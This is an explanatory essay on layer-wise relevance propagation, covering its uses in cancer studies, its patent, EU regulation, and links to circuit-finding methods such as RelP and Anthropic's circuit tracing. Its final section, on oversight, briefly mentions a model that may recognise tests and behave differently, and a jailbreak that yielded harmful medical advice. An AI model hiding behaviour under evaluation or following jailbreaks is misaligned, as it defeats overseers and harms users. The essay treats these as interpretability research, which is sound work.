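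To check these results, Keyl and colleagues applied the same approach to 3,288 lung cancer patients in the United States. For variables present in both datasets, the average effects agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.9, while the interactions agreed less well, at 0.59. The average effects also had a correlation of 0.85 with those of a Cox model, a standard regression for survival data. This is reassuring, but it also means that a doctor interested in average effects could have learned most of them from the Cox model. LRP adds detail about individual patients and interactions, for which the evidence from the second dataset is weaker.

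The scores also describe the network's prediction, not the effect of a treatment. If high C-reactive protein raises the predicted risk, lowering it would not necessarily help the patient live longer. Keyl and colleagues present the individual profiles as a potential "clinician's guide", so they are a research result and not yet a tool in routine care.

#### A lung cancer study without LRP

BIFOLD announced the study by Schallenberg and colleagues in November 2025. In BIFOLD's *AI Improves Lung Cancer Diagnostics*, Müller says the study shows what "multimodal, explainable AI" can do. However, the study's explanations do not come from LRP.

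The researchers took tissue samples from 1,168 patients who had had lung tumours removed in Berlin or Cologne, and stained them for 12 proteins. AI models located 53 million cells and determined which proteins each cell carried, so the researchers could distinguish 43 cell types. They then counted the cells within 34 micrometres of each cell and sorted these neighbourhoods into ten "niches" for each of the two main types of lung cancer. A Cox model predicted survival from the tumour's stage and its mix of niches.

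The method is explainable because a pathologist can recognise the features that the final model uses. In both cancer types, for example, areas packed with tumour cells and almost free of immune cells were more common in high-risk tumours. This step doesn't need a heatmap, though the networks that identify the cells remain hard to interpret.

The Clever Hans studies had a more direct influence on work by Schallenberg and colleagues. In preliminary experiments, models given all the stains at once used correlations between proteins as a shortcut. Such a model might misjudge the unusual cells that matter, so the team trained 12 separate models, each given the ordinary tissue image and a single stain.

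They developed the survival models on the Berlin patients and tested them on 109 Cologne patients for each cancer type. The table gives the C-index, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Information used | Adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour stage | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Stage and cell densities | 0.644 (0.546–0.738) | 0.674 (0.565–0.773) |
| Stage and niches | 0.665 (0.566–0.758) | 0.692 (0.597–0.781) |

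Schallenberg and colleagues summarise the last row as improvements of 14% and 47% in the part of the C-index above 0.5, which is the score expected by chance. For squamous cell carcinoma, this part rises from 0.130 to 0.192, or about 47%. For adenocarcinoma, it rises from 0.133 to 0.165, which is 24%, not 14%. Their percentages for cell densities fit the same formula, so either the 14% or one of the adenocarcinoma scores is probably an error.

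A more serious problem is that the test included only 109 patients. All four intervals include the score for staging alone. The paper reports very small p-values for the improvement, but they appear to come from comparing repeated resamples of the same patients, and such p-values shrink as the number of resamples grows. I would treat the improvement as promising but not established.

The niche model moved about half of the stage 1 patients into a higher risk group. These patients' prognosis resembled that of stage 2 patients, for whom guidelines recommend chemotherapy after surgery. Chemotherapy might therefore help them too, but the study was retrospective and cannot show whether it would. According to Müller, prospective studies will follow.

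### Aignostics

Several of the lung study's authors work for Aignostics, a Berlin pathology company whose proprietary software aligned the tissue images. Frederick Klauschen, Viktor Matyas and Maximilian Alber founded the company in cooperation with Müller, according to the Berlin Institute of Health, whose accelerator programme supported the project. Klauschen is a pathologist who co-authored the 2015 LRP paper and leads a research group at BIFOLD. The institute gives the founding year as 2020, though the team had joined the programme in early 2018. Aignostics has grown to more than 100 employees, and its investors include the venture fund of the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim.

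In April 2020 the Berlin Institute of Health (2020) quoted Müller, as a co-founder, saying that the software creates heatmaps of the cells or image areas that were decisive for a classification. This description fits LRP, but also several other methods. *Aignostics*, a profile by the investor IBB Ventures, also traces the company's "Explainable AI" platform to research at Fraunhofer, Charité and TU Berlin.

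More recently, Aignostics has emphasized RudolfV, its base model for tissue images. In IBB Ventures' *Aignostics Secures $34 Million Series B to Enhance Precision Medicine with AI*, the company credits the model with letting it develop algorithms quickly and cheaply, and says it is turning the most popular ones into products. Schallenberg and colleagues used versions of RudolfV to check their cell counts. Aignostics is therefore evidence that people and ideas moved from the Berlin group into a company, but not that the company's current products depend on LRP.

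### Use by outsiders

Researchers with no obvious stake in LRP have also adopted it. Shajalal, Denef and colleagues (2023) used it to explain how neural networks assign patents to technical categories. They worked at universities in Siegen, Aachen and Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, at a different Fraunhofer institute and at the Berlin company AGENTS.inc. In *Applying Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation on U-Net Architectures*, Weinberger, Fröhler and colleagues (2025) adapted LRP to U-Nets, neural networks that divide an image into regions, such as organs on a scan. Regulatory requirements for AI in medicine and transport motivated their work.

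These papers show that outsiders can apply the method to new tasks, but they do not show that it works better than the alternatives. The independent test by You and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence on that point, and its results were mixed.

LRP competes with other explanation methods, such as SHAP. *Explainable artificial intelligence for personalized prognosis in pancreatic cancer* (2026), a study from Taiwan, uses SHAP with much the same aim as the Essen study. It draws on a nationwide cancer registry to identify which factors affect survival, how they interact and how their importance varies between patients. One study cannot establish a trend, but it shows that researchers can get this kind of patient-level explanation without LRP.

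The term "Clever Hans" may have spread more easily than the method, since people can use the term without adopting particular software. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, for example, comes from researchers in India, mostly at Banaras Hindu University.

There is much less evidence of industrial use. Fraunhofer HHI states that XAI techniques are widespread in industry and that LRP is "still used worldwide", but it names no companies. AGENTS.inc contributed to a research paper, and Aignostics is a spin-off, but neither case provides evidence of a commercial product that relies on LRP. There is also no well-documented deployment by a company unconnected to the group.

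### Software and the patent

Lack of software is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Alber, who later co-founded Aignostics, led the development of iNNvestigate, a package that brought LRP and other methods to the Keras programming library. For PyTorch, which most researchers now use, the group released Zennit. The paper that introduced Zennit also introduced CoRelAy and ViRelAy, which help users find patterns across the explanations of a whole dataset. Meta's explanation library Captum also includes LRP, which is a sign of recognition from outside Berlin. However, Captum offers many competing methods, and its users may never choose LRP.

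LXT, the software for AttnLRP, applies LRP to transformers by replacing parts of the model's backward calculation, so that multiplying a unit's activation by its gradient gives its LRP score. The method is easy to run once someone has adapted it to a model. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported. Support for Qwen 3 is still experimental because too much of the attribution goes to the first token. Users of the newest models may therefore have to wait for support or adapt the rules themselves, which methods based only on outputs do not require.

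The legal position is less clear. LXT's documentation says that the package has a BSD-3 licence, "which means that LRP is a patented technology" that people may use free of charge only for personal and scientific purposes. This does not follow, because the standard BSD-3 licence allows commercial use of the code and does not mention patents. A patent is separate from the software licence and can cover a method no matter who wrote the program, so switching to Captum's version would not necessarily solve the problem. The documentation does not say what a commercial licence costs or how to get one.

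Samek described the group's LRP tools as "open-source software" in Fraunhofer's *A look inside neural networks* (2019). Open-source software can still implement a patented method, so a company that reads only that description could easily misjudge its legal position.

The patent may have slowed industrial use. A company lawyer who reads "only for personal and scientific purposes" may well advise developers to choose another method. But I have found no direct evidence of this, such as a company that dropped LRP because of the licence. SHAP and LIME would probably be more popular even without the patent, since they work with any model. The lack of documented deployments is also only weak evidence of low use, because companies rarely disclose which tools they use to inspect their models.

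### Influence on regulation

Fraunhofer HHI also claims that XAI techniques "form part of regulatory frameworks", citing the "right to explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act. Both laws require some kind of explanation, but neither prescribes LRP or any other XAI technique.

Article 13 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in many medical devices. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. A provider could use attribution scores for part of this, but much of Article 13 concerns ordinary documentation.

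Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision that affects them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a bank refused someone a loan, LRP might show that low income contributed most to the credit score. The applicant would also need to know whether an employee reviewed the score and what the bank's cut-off was, which LRP would not show.

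The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated decisions about them, twenty years before the LRP paper, so the idea did not come from research on neural networks. In February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a heatmap.

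The laws therefore create demand for explanation methods, as the paper by Weinberger and colleagues illustrates, but this is not evidence that the Berlin group influenced the laws. The group's role in advisory work is more visible. Samek co-wrote "Explainable AI", a white paper for the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts. According to BIFOLD, the white paper's guiding question was "Who should be told what, how and for what purpose?" The white paper is expert advice and has no legal force.

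## Berlin's methods in mechanistic interpretability

Most people who use LRP want to know which parts of an input a model relied on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know which internal parts the model used to turn that input into its answer, what each part did and how the parts passed results to one another. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour. Early work in both fields included image models, but mechanistic interpretability research is now mostly on language models.

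They also judge success differently. A heatmap does well if deleting the highest-scoring pixels or words changes the output the most, while a circuit does well if the network still shows the behaviour after researchers switch off everything outside the circuit.

Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability were never completely separate, because layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores every internal unit as it works backward to the input. The Berlin group used these scores before it worked on language-model circuits.

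### From pixels to neurons

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), a method for showing what a model recognises as well as where. CRP follows the relevance of one internal unit at a time. It blocks the relevance that flows through the other units in the same layer and passes only the chosen unit's share down to the pixels.

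In the earlier example with two inputs and two hidden units, the ordinary LRP scores of the inputs were 6 and 1. Of these scores, 4 and 2 pass through the first hidden unit, and 2 and −1 through the second. CRP thus splits one heatmap into several that add up to the original.

To find out what a unit responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collected the images in which it was most relevant to a prediction, rather than the usual set of images that activate it most, because a unit can be active without affecting the output. For a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head, while Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) gave the most relevance to units for dotted plumage. In another network, they traced a unit for "animal on branch" back to units in lower layers for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. The resulting graph resembles a circuit, but it describes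 a single image, and the researchers named the units by looking at examples.

SemanticLens automates the naming of neurons by feeding each neuron's example images to a model like CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*). A user can then search a network's neurons with a query such as "watermark". In a widely used image classifier, the class "ox" depended partly on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers tested this by generating pictures that contained these but no ox. When a picture contained only one of the three, its ox score was easy to distinguish from those of real oxen, but when it contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions more than half the time.

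This work extends the search for Clever Hans predictors to the network's internals. It is limited because its labels depend on how a second model represents the images, and because the researchers had to approximate CRP for vision transformers, where it was not yet available.

### Patching and its gradient shortcut

The group began studying language-model circuits through activation patching, a technique from mechanistic interpretability. In a standard test, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should answer "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Researchers run the model on both prompts and record its activations. They then repeat the first run, replace one activation with its value from the second, and measure how far the model's prediction shifts from "Mary" to "John". A large shift means the activation carried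 information about who gave the bag.

Each activation needs its own run. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 1,200 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which cuts the computation by a factor of about 30,000. The estimate for a part $n$ is

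$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \left(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n},$$

where $L$ measures the model's preference between the two answers. The formula assumes that $L$ changes in a straight line as the activation changes. Nanda, who began the work at Anthropic in early 2022, found this a decent approximation for small activations, such as the output of one head, and a bad one for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. Nanda therefore recommended attribution patching for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then check with more rigorous methods.

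One cause of the errors is normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. In the simplest case, a layer divides a number by its absolute value, so an input of 2 gives 1. If a patch replaces 2 with −2, the output falls by 2. The gradient predicts no change, because nearby inputs such as 2.1 also give 1. Treating the divisor as a constant 2 correctly predicts the fall. But freezing the divisor in this way can also make the prediction worse. If the patch replaces 2 with 4, the output stays at 1, as the gradient predicts, while the frozen version predicts a rise of 1.

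The Berlin group had already met this problem in explaining inputs. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that when one multiplies gradients by activations, the share of relevance that survives a normalisation layer is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, only about 1% survives. Their method, the CP-LRP described earlier, therefore treats the divisor as a constant as well as the attention weights. A programmer only has to mark these quantities as constants and then multiply gradients by activations as usual. Ali and colleagues credited the same strategy to 2019 work on LSTMs, an older kind of language network, whose authors included Montavon, Müller and Samek.

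### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined the two lines of work. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps Nanda's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from LRP:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \left(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\right) \cdot \rho(n).$$

Here $\rho$ is the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. The method treats several parts of a transformer as constants:

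- the divisor in normalisation layers
- the nonlinear factor in activation functions, which determines how much of a unit's input passes through
- the attention weights, as an option that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe but did not use in their tests

Some models also multiply two signals in a "gate", and RelP halves the gradient there. For example, if a gate multiplies 3 by 4, gradient times input gives each factor the full product of 12, a total of 24. Halving gives each factor 6, which adds up to the output of 12. Without this correction, a path through ten gates would count 1,024 times. AttnLRP uses the same equal split, which You and colleagues criticised.

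The tests used LRP's basic rule for ordinary linear layers rather than the epsilon or gamma rules, so RelP as tested is best understood as a gradient with a few corrections from the LRP literature.

In their main test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 prompt pairs like the one about John and Mary on eight models. They measured how closely each shortcut's results correlated with those of real activation patching, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The MLP layers in the table below are the ones that process each token separately.

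| Part of the model | Method | GPT-2 Large | Qwen2-7B | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.230 | 0.61 |
| Residual stream | RelP | 0.853 | 0.549 | 0.84 |
| Attention outputs | Attribution patching | 0.461 | 0.395 | 0.82 |
| Attention outputs | RelP | 0.965 | 0.569 | 0.91 |
| MLP outputs | Attribution patching | 0.006 | 0.471 | 0.48 |
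| MLP outputs | RelP | 0.956 | 0.622 | 0.93 |

RelP came closer than attribution patching to the real patching effects in 23 of 24 comparisons. The most striking result, a rise from 0.006 to 0.956 for GPT-2 Large, is also the least typical, since attribution patching did much better on every other model. Gains were smaller for attention outputs, where plain gradients usually worked well already. All the models were small or medium-sized, and on the largest, Qwen2-7B, RelP accounted for less than 40% of the variation in the real effects, so its accuracy on much larger models is an open question.

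Activation patching is also an imperfect standard. If either of two parts is enough to produce an answer, replacing just one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. A shortcut that matched activation patching perfectly would have the same flaw.

The paper is the clearest direct link between the two fields. Rezaei Jafari and Eberle worked at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and their co-author Nanda had proposed attribution patching. The acknowledgements list federal funding for BIFOLD and support from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers during which Rezaei Jafari completed the foundational experiments.

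### Neuron circuits at Transluce

The most developed use of Berlin's methods elsewhere comes from Transluce, a US non-profit lab that builds tools for overseeing AI systems. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that single neurons can be just as good units of a circuit as the features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Many researchers had trained SAEs because they assumed that single neurons mix too many concepts to be useful units.

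Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance whether the model continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" or "has". They scored the neurons on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and kept those with the highest scores. On new sentences, they set all the other neurons to their average activations. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

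where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness.

RelP accounts for only part of the reduction in circuit size. Earlier comparisons had measured the output of each MLP layer, after the layer combines its neurons' activations. Measuring the neurons before this step made circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. RelP then closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs, and needed one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients.

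On a benchmark whose circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP had no clear advantage over an older method that uses ordinary gradients. Arora and colleagues' scores, where lower is better, average 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for the older method over five tasks, although they call RelP the best-performing method on this benchmark.

The researchers also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used RelP to select 257 neurons, then picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups, including one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change inside the model and then made it.

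Arora and colleagues state in a footnote that they developed the attribution method concurrently with the Berlin team and adopted the name RelP for simplicity. They therefore reached the method partly on their own, but they also drew on Berlin research, citing Ali and colleagues for the linear approximation and attributing the halving rule to LRP.

Transluce's follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the interpretation. It describes each neuron by the input tokens that drive it and the outputs it promotes, groups similar neurons, and has language models write and score a description of each group. It groups the neurons by spectral clustering, which SpRAy used on heatmaps, but the technique is standard, so its use alone is not evidence of borrowing.

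OpenAI named Transluce as one of four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). This shows trust in Transluce, but it is not evidence that the assessors use RelP.

### Anthropic's circuit tracing

The best-known work on circuits in language models comes from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a "transcoder", a substitute for the MLP layers built from more interpretable features. For each prompt, they froze the attention weights and normalisation divisors and added back whatever the transcoder got wrong. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. These contributions form an "attribution graph", in which each connection's strength is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a gradient computed with the frozen parts held constant.

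Apart from the transcoder, this is the same calculation that Ali and colleagues had proposed three years earlier for explaining inputs.

| Work | Attention weights | Normalisation divisor | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Constant | Constant | Ordinary gradient |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, as tested | Ordinary gradient | Constant | Nonlinear factor constant, gates halved |
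| Arora and colleagues | Constant | Constant | Nonlinear factor constant, gates halved |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Constant | Constant | Replaced by a transcoder |

The resemblance does not show that Anthropic borrowed from Berlin. Ameisen and colleagues name two 2024 transcoder studies as the most similar work. They call freezing attention a standard approach and cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers that explored it in depth. That paper appeared before Ali and colleagues' paper but after the Berlin group's work on LSTMs.

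Independent rediscovery is also mathematically plausible. Dividing a transformer's output into a sum of contributions requires dealing with every nonlinear part, and the simplest way is to hold it constant. Two groups attempting this could easily arrive at the same rules. For attention, rediscovery seems the better explanation.

The case for direct influence is stronger where researchers use RelP by name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of five models by Li and Subramani at Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern universities, uses it as one of two methods for finding circuits. RelP has been adopted, but it is too recent to have a long record of use.

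### What circuits could add to oversight

When a model may recognise a test, researchers could use circuit tracing to look for the units that represent "this is a test", check whether they feed into the model's decision, and suppress them to see whether it acts differently. Heatmaps do not allow this experiment. Most of the circuits described above concern much simpler behaviour, such as naming a state capital. The closest result is in *ADAG*, where Arora and colleagues studied a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. They found groups of neurons responsible for the harmful medical advice that followed, and could steer the model through them.

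Freezing attention leaves a serious gap in Anthropic's graphs, which show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945, option B, from a list of years for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked B because it had marked B as correct, but omitted the step in which it identified the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". Transluce's neuron circuits also freeze attention.

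Transcoders reproduce a model imperfectly, and the difference appears in the graph as unexplained error. In one example, a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling and the model refused. Almost everything the graph showed for the garbled words was error, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A transcoder is likely to do worst on unusual prompts, which are the ones an overseer most needs to understand. Neuron circuits avoid this error because they use the model's own parts.

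Different methods also find different circuits. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a method based on integrated gradients on six tasks. For attention heads and MLP layers, the overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task was 0.23, where 1 means identical. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 parts each would share about 37. For neurons, the overlap was 0.16. Two auditors using different methods could therefore reach different conclusions.

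Even with a single method, circuits vary from one example to the next. Li and Subramani looked for neurons that recurred in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples, and with RelP these made up only 4.5% of a typical example's circuit. Removing them hurt performance on that task far more than on other tasks. But finding the circuit behind one harmful answer may do little to explain the next, even if the request is similar.

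Reading the circuits also takes a lot of work. Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand, a process they call labour-intensive. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports useful annotations from a language model, but only for one studied model, one annotator and a small set of tasks. Overseers who rely on such annotations also have to check the annotating model.

Most of these methods explain one output token at a time, whereas an AI agent may produce thousands of tokens before it does something harmful. Standard patching also needs a second prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, and a long task may have no obvious candidate. Transluce's version can avoid the second prompt by comparing each activation with zero, but someone still has to decide which of the agent's many outputs to trace.
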